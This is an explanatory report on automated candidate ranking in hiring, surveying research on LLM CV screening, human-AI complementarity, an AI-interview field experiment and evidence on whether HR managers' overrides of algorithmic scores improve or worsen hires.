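# When HR professionals and automated rankings disagree: efficiency, expert judgment and the decision to override

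## How does an automated ranking come to contradict a recruiter?

Automated candidate ranking uses software to score job applicants and put them in order, so that the people hiring can start with the most promising. "Ranking" here covers a place in a list, a match percentage, a test score or a pass/fail flag. Employers buy the software mainly to save time, and they usually leave the decision to a recruiter or manager. Sooner or later, that person finds an applicant near the bottom of the list whom they would have put near the top.

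SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, surveyed members of its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of those who answered, 39% said their HR function used AI and 27% said it used AI in recruiting, more than in any other area of HR. The figures are unweighted, and SHRM gives two different sample sizes (1,908 and 1,722), so differences of a point or two mean little. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a poll of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume Genius, a company that sells CV-writing tools, in which 79% said their company used AI somewhere in hiring, including scheduling and logistics. Only 35% said it used AI to screen or rank applications, which is much closer to SHRM's figures.

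### Who decides, and what the software gives them

Hiring begins when the hiring manager, who will supervise the new employee, decides what the work requires and a recruiter turns that into a job description. Software now drafts many of these descriptions. In a SHRM survey from February 2025, 66% of organisations that used AI in recruiting used it to write job descriptions, while 44% used it to screen CVs. The description affects the later ranking because some ranking systems have no other information about what the employer is looking for.

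*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) divides hiring into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection, with loose boundaries between them. Sourcing means building a pool of candidates. Recruiters do most of it, though in small companies the hiring manager may do it. In *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 recruiters and HR professionals and describe sourcing tools that work like search engines. The recruiter enters criteria or an ideal profile and gets a list of people, with the closest matches first.

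Screening narrows the applicants to those worth interviewing. Recruiters, HR managers and hiring managers may all take part, and most of the conflicts in this report arise at this stage. Screening by hand is slow. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) describes HR officers at one company who had to screen several pools of candidates with similar deadlines in the same week. Screening software varies widely. A chatbot asks about minimum requirements, such as a driving licence, and returns a pass or a fail. A written test produces a score, and a psychometric game or a recorded video interview produces a prediction about the applicant's traits or performance. Other products compare the CV with the job description by matching keywords or asking a language model for a rating.

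At the interview stage, HR staff and the hiring manager meet the remaining candidates, but software is also used here. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* gives the example of Amazon Connect Talent, which conducts interviews, analyses the answers and shows recruiters the results on a dashboard. At the offer stage, the hiring manager typically makes the final choice. Some tools estimate how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary, and others draft the offer letter.

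How much a ranking binds the person in charge depends on the software's settings. An article in Chief Talent Officer distinguishes four degrees of influence: software may assist, inform, recommend or determine. A list of 200 names in order of score is a recommendation. If someone adds a rule that automatically rejects the bottom 150, the same scores determine the outcome, and recruiters are unlikely to disagree with those rejections because they never see the candidates.

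### How the software arrives at an order

The simplest method, keyword matching, counts how often terms from the job description appear in the CV, usually giving more weight to rarer terms. One technical recruiter told Li and colleagues about a search for people with experience in Python, a programming language. The top-ranked candidate listed Python as one of several scripting languages but had never focused on the web development that the job involved.

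Most of the current argument concerns two more elaborate methods. In the first, a developer trains a statistical model on the employer's own history to predict an outcome, such as whether a past applicant got the job, how a supervisor rated the employee after a year, or how many months the employee stayed. The model predicts this outcome from facts the employer had when those people applied, such as their test answers, years of experience or moves in a psychometric game. The developer then runs the model on each new applicant and sorts the applicants by the result. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes game-based tests that look for similarity to current employees and names tenure (how long people stay) as a key target for sourcing and screening models.

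A score of this kind measures resemblance to the people whom the employer hired, kept or rated well. It tracks ability only as far as those earlier judgments did, and Fabris and colleagues list many ways those judgments fall short. Supervisors' ratings can reflect stereotypes or a good personal relationship, and each round of decisions produces the data for the next. The employer also never observes the work of people it turned away, so its records can't show how well they would have done. If its recruiters seldom hired anyone returning from a career break, the model has few such people to learn from, and its prediction for the next one is largely extrapolation.

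The second method needs no hiring records. The employer or vendor gives a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) the job description and an applicant's CV and asks for a rating. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, write this as *s* = *f*(*r*, *q*), where *r* is one CV, *q* is the list of criteria for the job and *s* is the score. The software scores every applicant this way and sorts them by *s*. In other designs, the model compares two CVs and picks the better one. Either way, the result is an estimate of how fully a CV covers the listed requirements. It doesn't account for how people with similar CVs later performed at this employer, or for anything the applicant or hiring manager didn't write down.

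Language models make that estimate fairly well when the differences are large. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of CVs in which one candidate had everything the other had plus one, two or three further qualifications relevant to the job. With three extra qualifications, GPT-5 picked the stronger candidate in 98 to 99% of pairs. With one, it did so in 83 to 90%, depending on which model had written the CVs, and when it failed, it usually refused to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. Newer models have since replaced those tested and may well do better. However, the CVs were synthetic, and the average across models was nine percentage points lower on anonymised real ones.

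Chen and Xiao tested whether rewording CVs changes how models rank candidates. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each CV with the same facts: plain bullet points, a padded version, continuous prose, AI-polished phrasing, and text with the kind of damage file conversion causes. Across six small open models, changing the presentation altered the result of between 28.5% and 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates (a tie that turned into a preference counted as a change). Even the most accurate model, which put the stronger candidate first in 78% of pairs, changed about 30% of its decisions. Commercial products may run on larger models, so these rates may not apply to them, but they are a reason to treat an exact position with caution. Castleman and colleagues suspect that in competitive recruitment many applicants differ by only one qualification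 or so. When scores are that close, a small shift in one score can move an applicant by dozens of places.

### Four sources of conflict

From here on, a conflict means that the ranking and the professional's own assessment point to different decisions about a candidate. In an invented example, two hundred people apply to manage payroll for a group of hospitals. One of them, Ruth, has eleven years of payroll experience followed by three years at home caring for her father. The software ranks her 140th, but the recruiter comes across her CV and would invite her to an interview.

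The recruiter's judgment and the ranking may be based on different information. The recruiter knows that the hospitals are about to replace their payroll system, which the job description doesn't mention, and has learned in a phone call that Ruth once led a similar replacement, which her CV describes only as "project work". Facts like these, which the professional has and the system lacks, are called private information. The system can also have information that the recruiter lacks. Ruth may have done badly in an online numeracy test that counted towards her score but that the recruiter never looked at.

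The recruiter and the ranking may also draw on the same facts but serve different goals. Suppose the developer trained the model to predict who will stay for at least two years, and that in the employer's records people with interrupted careers left sooner. Ruth's low rank could then be an accurate forecast of how long she would stay. But the recruiter wants someone who can run the January payroll without help. Recruiters also have their own goals, which do not always match the employer's. Li and colleagues report that companies judge recruiters by how long they take to fill a job, the number of interviews per offer, and how satisfied hiring managers and candidates are. A recruiter who must fill a vacancy by Friday therefore has a reason to favor Ruth that has little to do with how she would perform.

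Suppose instead that the recruiter and the model are both selecting for good job performance and both have the full CV. They can still weigh it differently. The model lowers Ruth's score a lot for three years without recent practice, while the recruiter thinks her eleven years of payroll work outweigh the gap. One recruiter in the interviews by Li and colleagues reported much success with people who were a 75 or 80% fit on paper and thrived in the job. That recruiter may be right to give less weight to fit on paper, but the evidence is one person's memory of the hires that went well. Finding out which weighting is better would require tracking how a large number of people like Ruth do in the job.

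The last possibility is an error by the software or the recruiter. The software may have missed Ruth's longest job when it extracted the text from her two-column CV, so her eleven years of experience became four. Or the recruiter may have misread a date, or warmed to Ruth because of where she studied. Fabris and colleagues cite research that found recruiters favoured graduates of prestigious institutions. An HR analyst told Li and colleagues that the names of schools and previous employers had swayed the choice of interns at his company.

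Real cases mix these causes. For example, an article in Chief Talent Officer lists career gaps for caregiving among the things a screening model might consistently misread, and "misread" could mean a missing fact, a questionable weight or a botched extraction. The number 140 looks the same whatever the cause, but the remedies differ. A missing fact can be added to the file, and a botched extraction can be run again. A dispute about weights needs data, and a clash of goals needs someone with the authority to say what the employer wants.

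### Following the ranking and overriding it

A recruiter overrides the ranking by deciding against it when it conflicts with their own assessment. A recruiter defers by following the ranking, whether they weigh the matter and give way or never form an opinion. Whether either decision was good depends on whether the recruiter's assessment of Ruth or her place in the ranking was more accurate.

| | The recruiter defers: no interview | The recruiter overrides: Ruth gets an interview |
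|---|---|---|
| **The ranking is right:** Ruth would do worse than those above her | Appropriate reliance | Mistaken override: the interview takes time, or a place, from a stronger applicant |
| **The ranking is wrong:** Ruth would do better than most of those above her | Mistaken deference: the employer loses a good payroll manager | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It describes a person's record over many decisions, and a simple example shows why it is hard to achieve. Suppose a recruiter and a ranking disagree on whether to interview 100 candidates, and the ranking is right about 70 of them. A recruiter who always defers makes 70 correct decisions. One who overrides the ranking 30 times, but picks those cases no better than at random, makes 58 correct decisions, 49 by following the ranking and 9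 by overriding it. If all mistakes are equally serious, overriding beats constant deference only when more than half of the overrides are correct. Complementarity, where person and system together decide better than either would alone, therefore depends on the recruiter knowing when to disagree.

Experience is a limited guide to whether overriding is wise, because the employer can judge the decision from Ruth's work only if the recruiter overrides the ranking and she gets the job. Even then, it takes time. If the recruiter defers, she goes elsewhere and the employer doesn't find out how she would have done.

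Looking into a conflict also takes time, which the employer bought the software to save. In SHRM's survey of February 2025, 89% of HR professionals whose organisations used AI in recruiting said that it saved time or made them more efficient, while 24% said that it had improved their ability to identify top candidates. These are users' opinions, which nobody checked against the quality of the hires. Suppose that reading a CV properly takes three minutes. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 of Ruth's 200 competitors spends an hour. Reading down the list as far as Ruth takes seven hours, not counting a phone call to ask about the project work.

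## What is human-AI complementarity, and when does it improve decisions?

Spending seven hours on a list that software has already sorted makes sense only if the recruiter adds something the ranking lacks. The usual argument for using both is that people and software are good at different things. Management researchers call this difference in strengths complementarity. Their use of the term is looser than the strict one used so far, because people and software with different strengths don't necessarily make better decisions together.

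### Three kinds of difficulty

Jarrahi (2018), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, makes a widely cited case for complementarity in the looser sense. He argues that decisions in organisations typically involve complexity, uncertainty and equivocality. AI helps with complexity because it can process more information than a person and does so analytically, while people's more holistic and intuitive approach helps with uncertainty and equivocality. This fits the older idea of intelligence augmentation, that designers should build AI to add to what people contribute rather than to replace them.

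A decision is complex when it involves more facts and connections between them than a person can keep in mind. The hospital payroll job drew 200 applications. If each CV contains thirty relevant facts, the recruiter has 6,000 to compare. The recruiter may well give a payroll certificate more weight at nine in the morning than at five in the afternoon, whereas a fixed scoring model gives it the same weight every time.

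A decision is uncertain when people lack information about their options or the consequences. For example, nobody knows how Ruth will cope with a new payroll system after three years away from work. The employer has records of few people like her, none of whom have used the new system. The recruiter can at least phone one of her former colleagues, or think through what she would have to do in her first month.

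Equivocality means that people interpret the same situation in conflicting ways. Under Amernic and Craig's (1992) definition, reproduced in Law Insider's *Equivocality definition*, the people involved aren't certain which questions to ask. Suppose the finance director wants a payroll manager who will keep the present routine running, while the head of HR wants one who will replace it. More data about the applicants wouldn't resolve their disagreement about the job. They have to negotiate, and a recruiter can get them to do so. A ranking produced before they agree will reflect whichever version of the job went into the job description.

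Jarrahi's argument is conceptual, and the match between types of difficulty and decision-makers is less neat in practice. Statistical models can also handle uncertainty. With enough records, a model can estimate how likely someone is to stay for two years, while a recruiter's intuition about an unprecedented case may be little better than a guess. The argument also divides the work between people and models without establishing who should prevail when they disagree. Ruth's application is part of a complex comparison and is also uncertain in itself. Jarrahi's scheme therefore supports someone who defends her rank because the model weighed all 200 CVs consistently, but it also supports the recruiter who replies that her history is too unusual for the model to judge.

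### Arranging the work

Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, distinguish automation, in which a machine takes over a human task, from augmentation, in which people work closely with machines on a task. They argue that managers can't neatly separate the two, because each affects the other over time and across related tasks. They are replying to business books that advise companies to favour augmentation.

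For example, recruiters might spend a year working with a developer to find out which answers to a screening question matter. Once the rule looks reliable, the employer lets the software apply it alone, and the recruiters meet only the applicants who passed. When the job changes, recruiters who haven't seen an unfiltered pool for two years are badly placed to notice that the rule no longer works.

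*Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) describes three ways to use AI in decisions. An organisation can delegate a decision entirely to AI. It can have AI and people decide in sequence, with either going first. Or it can have each decide separately and combine the results by a rule, such as a vote or a weighted average. The best choice depends on five factors, including the number of options, the speed required and whether anyone needs to understand how the decision was made.

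When a recruiter and a ranking disagree, it matters a great deal whether the recruiter or the software assessed the candidates first. CV screening usually puts the software first, which saves the most time, but a recruiter who reads only the top 20 CVs can't correct a mistake about a qualified candidate ranked 140th. If the recruiter first picks out everyone who could do the job, the software ranks a list that includes that candidate, but the employer has to pay the recruiter to read every CV. The employer can also combine the two assessments under a rule that fixes how much each one counts, which settles disagreements in advance.

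### What it takes to beat the better of the two

Whether any of these arrangements achieves complementarity in the strict sense is a question of accuracy. The person and the system together must make a larger share of correct decisions than the more accurate of the two would make alone:

accuracy of the pair > max(accuracy of the person, accuracy of the system)

Beating the less accurate partner isn't enough, because the employer could get a better result by leaving the decision to the other one.

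In an invented example, a recruiter and an automated ranking both produce a yes-or-no answer on whether to interview each of 100 applicants, and someone later establishes which answers were correct.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Recruiter right** | 58 | 12 |
| **Recruiter wrong** | 22 | 8 |

The system alone makes 80 correct decisions (58 + 22) and the recruiter alone makes 70 (58 + 12). At least one of them is right in 92 cases, so somebody who always knew which to believe would make 92 correct decisions. Both are wrong in the other 8, so choosing between them can't correct those mistakes. Because there are only two possible answers, they also agree in those 8 cases, and no disagreement alerts anyone to the error.

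The first condition for complementarity is that the human and the AI make different errors. In the example, the recruiter is right in 12 of the 20 cases that the system gets wrong. If the recruiter were still right 70 times, but only in cases that the system also got right, even a perfect judge of whom to believe would score 80, and the recruiter's work would add nothing. If the recruiter were right in all 20 cases that the system gets wrong, the highest possible score would be 100. The recruiter's overall accuracy is the same in all three versions. A recruiter who looks for the same keywords in the same CV as the software is likely to add little, while one who has information the software lacks has a better chance of catching what it misses.

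The second condition is that someone can tell which of the two to trust in a given case. The recruiter and the system disagree in 34 cases. The system is right in 22 of them and the recruiter in 12, or 35%. If the recruiter overrides the ranking in ten of these cases and is right in seven, the total rises from 80 to 84, because the overrides correct seven errors and introduce three. If the recruiter picks the ten cases at random, about 3.5 of the overrides will be right and 6.5 wrong, and the total falls to 77 on average. If the recruiter overrides the ranking in all 34, the total falls to 70, the recruiter's own score.

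More generally, let *a* be the share of the 12 good opportunities that the recruiter takes, and *b* the share of the 22 bad ones. The total is 80 + 12*a* − 22*b*, which exceeds 80 only if *a* is more than 1.83 times *b* (22 divided by 12). A recruiter who overrides in 60% of the cases where they are right must therefore override in fewer than 33% of the cases where they are wrong. Feeling sure is a useful signal only if recruiters feel sure much more often when they are right than when they are wrong. The requirement gets stricter as the system improves relative to the recruiter, because the system is then right in a larger share of the conflicts.

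Both conditions take time to meet, because the recruiter can't know which 34 cases are conflicts without forming an opinion on all 100. At three minutes per CV, that takes five hours. In the version with seven good overrides out of ten, the employer gets four more correct decisions, and whether they justify the time depends on the job. The recruiter's accuracy may also slip if they come to rely on the ranking, as Dell'Acqua found in an experiment with recruiters.

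Real employers can't fill in the table, because they never see how the rejected applicants would have done. Researchers have to work around this. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, for example, looked at how long hired workers stayed. The table also requires agreement on what a correct decision is. If the finance director and the head of HR want different payroll managers, one could count the same interview as a success and the other as a mistake.

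### What the experiments find

Outside hiring, researchers can often test people, an AI system and the two together on the same task with known answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathers 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers (people paid for small tasks online), so the results apply more to people in general than to HR professionals.

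Vaccaro and colleagues use "synergy" for what this report calls complementarity, and "human augmentation" for the weaker result in which the pair beats the person alone. They measure both with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations. On average, the pair did better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If performance on the measured task was all that mattered, it would have been better on average to let the better performer work alone.

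Results varied very widely around the average, and Vaccaro and colleagues looked for factors that might explain why. The most striking was whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, adding the AI produced a better result than either achieved alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study that used the same interface and pool of participants for both. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in each task. In the first, spotting fake hotel reviews, participants were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Since a review is either fake or genuine, the arithmetic of the recruiter example applies, and the participants' bad overrides must have outnumbered their good ones by about four in every hundred decisions. In the second,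 identifying birds in photographs, participants were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the second condition above. It is also awkward for employers, because it means human oversight may add least where the software is strongest.

The type of task mattered too. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as a recruiter does in deciding whether to interview someone, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19). This positive estimate rested on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence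 or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, which suggests that giving recruiters reasons for a score may not be enough to help them override it more wisely.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, as in most CV screening. Only three experiments decided in advance which parts of a task the person would do and which the AI would do. The average effect in these experiments was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with only four comparisons it is too imprecise to show much. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that the arrangements researchers choose to study may not resemble those companies use.

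Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI, closer to the models that employers train on their own hiring records than to the language models that now rate CVs. A follow-up in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) included only experiments with generative AI and found 420 papers with 1,955 comparisons. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). For 171 of the comparisons, the researchers had also tested the AI alone, and there the pair again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The two collections hardly overlap, so their agreement is good evidence that the problem wasn't limited to older AI.

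The new analysis also gives some support to dividing up the work, since pairs did better by both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. People gained more from working with the AI when it explained its output, in contrast to the earlier finding. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants, so experienced recruiters might do better than the averages suggest. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, in what they describe as a sanity check.

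The average may also be poor because participants don't get the chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the first meta-analysis, argues that obstacles to learning keep people from adapting how they work with AI, and calls for experiments that build in learning and test its effects. If this is right, feedback could improve the average, though recruiters get little of it.

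### An AI interviews and a recruiter decides

In the largest hiring experiment to divide the work this way, Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) studied interviews at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs, of which 67,056 were eligible for the experiment. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of them to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. The remaining applicants could choose between the two.

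The AI and the recruiters interviewed applicants using the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, and both could adapt their follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results, even when the AI had conducted the interview, and decided whether the applicant was good enough for an offer.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a human interviewer. Of all applicants, 5.42% in the AI group and 4.62% in the human group took the job and were still in it a month later. For every 1,000 applicants, the AI group had about ten more offers and eight more people who stayed at least a month.

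Recruiters could have made more offers, and so more hires, simply by becoming more lenient. But retention gives no sign that the extra offers went to weaker candidates. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60.07% of those interviewed by the AI were still employed after a month, compared with 56.52% of the others. This comparison is less secure than the first, because people who accept offers are no longer a random sample of applicants. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the hired workers' productivity didn't decline.

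Jabarian and Henkel think that the AI collected more useful information. Half of its interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of those led by recruiters. This is probably partly because recruiters more often stopped an interview when the applicant failed a requirement, for example by living too far away. The AI's interviews also had more of the features associated with job offers in recruiter-led interviews, such as more exchanges. However, about 7% of the AI's interviews broke down for technical reasons, and in 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to it.

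In the revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the advantage to consistency. When recruiters conduct the same interview in different ways, some of the differences between applicants' interviews come from the interviewers. The AI reduces this noise while still responding to what each applicant says, so the person who decides has clearer evidence. In Jarrahi's terms, the software helped with complexity and also reduced uncertainty by getting more information from the applicants.

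The company's recruiters had not expected this. When Jabarian and Henkel asked them after the experiment to predict the results, 61% thought the AI's interviews would be of lower quality. Asked about retention, 48% expected fewer of the AI's applicants to stay, and only 13% expected more. The recruiters knew the work well but were poor judges of where the software would do better, which matters for any arrangement that relies on such people to decide when to trust it.

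Recruiters also treated the AI's interviews differently when deciding on offers. Among applicants who came in person, a one-standard-deviation increase in the recruiter's interview score was associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of an offer if the recruiter had conducted the interview, but only about 7 points if the AI had. Recruiters appear to have given somewhat more weight to the language test instead. Relying less on an interview they had only read or heard may be reasonable, or it may waste good information. To find out, researchers would need to compare the recruiters' weights with those that best predict job performance.

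The AI could also interview applicants much sooner after they applied, but the queue then shifted to the recruiters evaluating the interviews. Recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one led by a person, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

Random assignment and a very large sample make this strong evidence that the new process worked better at this company. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the AI itself. Recruiters evaluated their own interviews in one group and interviews they hadn't conducted in the other, so some of the effect could come from having someone other than the interviewer do the evaluation. A month is also a short time to judge a hire, and these were entry-level jobs in an industry where people leave quickly. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended,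 Jabarian took an unpaid position there as Chief AI Economist.

The experiment doesn't establish complementarity in the strict sense either, because no group had the AI both interview applicants and make the hiring decision. The AI and the recruiter together did better than a recruiter who did both jobs, but an AI that did both might have done better or worse than the pair. The AI also didn't tell recruiters whom to hire, so they had no recommendation to override. Software did rank people who applied online, but at an earlier stage, before any human or AI interview. It scored how much detail they had given about themselves and screened out those below a threshold.

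## When HR managers overruled a score, were they right?

The Philippine experiment couldn't test how well recruiters do when they reject a recommendation, but psychologists have studied a closely related question since 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting how a person will turn out. Both use the same test results, interview ratings and biographical facts. Mechanical combination merges the data by a fixed rule, such as adding up the scores, while in holistic judgment a person merges them in their head. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes holistic judgment as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, a description that would fit many hiring meetings.

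### A formula against an expert

Fixed rules tend to predict more accurately than experts, though often not by much. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that fixed rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

The main evidence on hiring is a 2013 meta-analysis, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, which covers 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues matched the data available to the formula and the expert as closely as they could. With one partial exception, the formula never used information that the expert lacked, and in many cases the expert had more.

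They compared the methods by validity, the correlation between predictions and later outcomes. A validity of 0 means the predictions were useless, and 1 means they were perfect.

| What they tried to predict | Mechanical combination | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |

For job performance, the formula's validity was more than 50% higher than that of experts' holistic judgment. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires three applicants in ten can lose a quarter of the benefit of its selection procedure by letting experts combine the data holistically. For example, if picking names at random would give 50 good employees in every 100 hires and a fixed rule would give 70, holistic judgment would give about 65.

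Earlier research that Kuncel and colleagues review suggests that inconsistency explains why the experts did worse despite knowing the jobs and the organisations. Experts give too much weight to whatever stands out, and they weigh the same facts differently from one candidate to the next. A recruiter might normally count a three-year career gap heavily against a candidate but forgive it after a pleasant phone call. On average, such adjustments improve predictions little or not at all. A formula that applies an expert's own usual weights to every candidate predicts better than the expert does.

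Defenders of holistic judgment reply that jobs change, and that a person can adapt to the change while a formula can't. Kuncel and colleagues answer that the research contains no example of this, that the main components of jobs have been quite stable, and that a formula still predicts well when its weights are somewhat off. If a job did change, they argue, experts could choose new weights for the formula. This is a good answer when the change concerns something the employer already scores. It is less convincing for Ruth, the payroll manager ranked 140th, because her file doesn't mention her experience of replacing a payroll system. Someone has to notice that this experience matters and ask her about it before a formula can include it.

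The evidence is also weaker than the averages suggest. There are only seventeen studies, several of them more than fifty years old, and the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five work and academic outcomes under the strictest statistical correction. People produced much of the information that went into the formulas, including interview ratings and scores for simulated work tasks. The results therefore favour having experts gather the information and a formula combine it. The studies compared experts with a formula, but they didn't test what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and may overrule it.

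### Fifteen firms and a traffic-light score

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, had records of managers in that position. A company that sells job tests gave them data from 15 client firms, all hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service work. They can't name the job but compare it to data entry, grading standardised tests or answering calls.

Before the firms bought the test, their HR managers recommended applicants based on interviews and CVs. Afterwards, they also saw a colour for each applicant, which an algorithm derived from an online questionnaire about skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. Green meant high potential (48% of applicants), yellow moderate potential (32%) and red the lowest rating (20%). The firms encouraged managers to take the colour into account but let them hire whoever they preferred. The records from after testing began cover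 about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

The main outcome was tenure. The median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training, so each early departure was expensive. This made tenure a better measure of success here than it would be in most jobs.

Managers could only be wrong to ignore the test if it contained useful information. Hoffman and colleagues could check this because the firms introduced the test at different locations at different times. After a location began testing, its new hires stayed just over 25% longer than would otherwise be expected, and the share who stayed at least a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. These firms had chosen to buy the test, presumably because they expected it to help, so other firms might gain less.

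Managers still hired against the colour ratings quite often. Hoffman and colleagues call it an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired.

### Telling private information from bias

A manager who picks a yellow applicant over a green one may know something relevant that the test doesn't measure. The manager may also have misjudged the applicant, or like them for reasons that don't benefit the firm. The employer sees the same hire in each case. Hoffman and colleagues built a model to show how a large number of such decisions can help tell these explanations apart.

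In the model, hiring an applicant is worth *a* to the firm. Green applicants are worth more than yellow ones on average, but the two groups overlap, so the best yellow applicants are worth more than many green ones. The manager sees the colour and also forms an impression of the applicant, for example in an interview:

*s* = *a* + *ε*

Here *s* is the impression and *ε* is random error. The smaller the error tends to be, the better the manager's private information. The manager then hires the applicants for whom they expect the highest value of

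*U* = (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

The letter *b* stands for anything that attracts the manager to an applicant but is unrelated to the applicant's value to the firm, such as a shared hobby or a trait that the manager wrongly believes makes people good at the job. The number *k*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the manager gives to *b*. An unbiased manager has a *k* of 0 and cares only about *a*.

Good private information leads managers to make more exceptions, because they can spot the yellow applicants who are better than their colour. A high *k* also leads to more exceptions, because the test doesn't measure *b*. But the two have opposite effects on the quality of hires. If managers made exceptions only because they were well informed, those who made more exceptions would hire people who stayed longer. If their hires leave sooner, bias or error must account for some of the exceptions. The method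 can't distinguish favouritism from an honest mistake, since both count as *b* in the model.

To compare managers fairly, the count of exceptions has to be adjusted for the applicants each manager could choose from. Suppose that five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs. A manager who hires two greens and one yellow has passed over three greens for the yellow, which counts as three exceptions. The manager could have made as many as 19 by hiring both reds and one yellow, so the exception rate is 3/19, or about 16%. In the data, the average rate was 22%, and some managers had consistently higher rates than others.

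### What happened to the exceptions

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location whose applicant pools were similar in size, share hired and mix of score colours. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) above average, the people hired stayed for about 6% less time, or about six days less for the median worker. Hoffman and colleagues calculate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers all had an exception rate at the 10th percentile than at one whose managers were all at the 90th.

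The test also lengthened tenure less at locations where managers overruled it more often. The gain was about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, about 9% at one with a rate one standard deviation above average, and about 45% at one with a rate one standard deviation below.

The managers don't seem to have traded tenure for speed, though it could be reasonable to hire someone who will leave early but work fast. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, such as the number of calls a worker handled, for about 62,000 workers. People hired by managers with high exception rates were no more productive. The estimate was slightly negative, and the data rule out all but a tiny benefit. But although the test predicted who would stay, green workers produced no more per hour than yellow or red ones, so an employer who cared mainly about output would have had less reason to follow it.

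The records contain hires but not job offers, so if every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire would wrongly count as an exception. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, which covered 84% of hires, and got similar results. A shortage of green applicants is therefore a less likely explanation, though some could still have declined offers.

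Nobody randomly assigned managers to make many or few exceptions, either. Some managers' green applicants may have been unusually weak in ways the colours didn't capture. But this would explain the results only if it kept happening to the same managers and not to colleagues at the same location whose applicants looked similar on paper.

It is harder to know how far the findings apply elsewhere. These workers did one simple task on their own. The HR managers generally didn't supervise them afterwards, so they had little chance to discover which hunches were wrong. Hoffman and colleagues think private information may be more valuable when the work is complex. The hospital payroll job is more complex, and a recruiter who talks to the finance director every week could learn from past hires.

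The average also hides managers who were good at making exceptions. A manager whose hires left early may still have made some excellent exceptions, just as 12 of the 34 possible overrides were correct in the earlier example of 100 decisions. Hoffman and colleagues warn that restricting discretion could be a mistake for managers who have valuable information. Their results support the conclusion that exceptions at these firms shortened tenure on balance, but they don't show what share of the exceptions were wrong.

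### The applicants nobody hired

HR managers who make an exception choose a yellow applicant over greens whom they turn away, perhaps after a bad interview. Suppose that yellow hires stayed for 100 days on average and that the rejected greens would have stayed for only 80. The managers were then right, even if the greens they hired stayed for 110 days, because they never had to choose between those greens and the yellows. An HR department that compared only the people it hired could wrongly conclude that the exceptions were mistakes.

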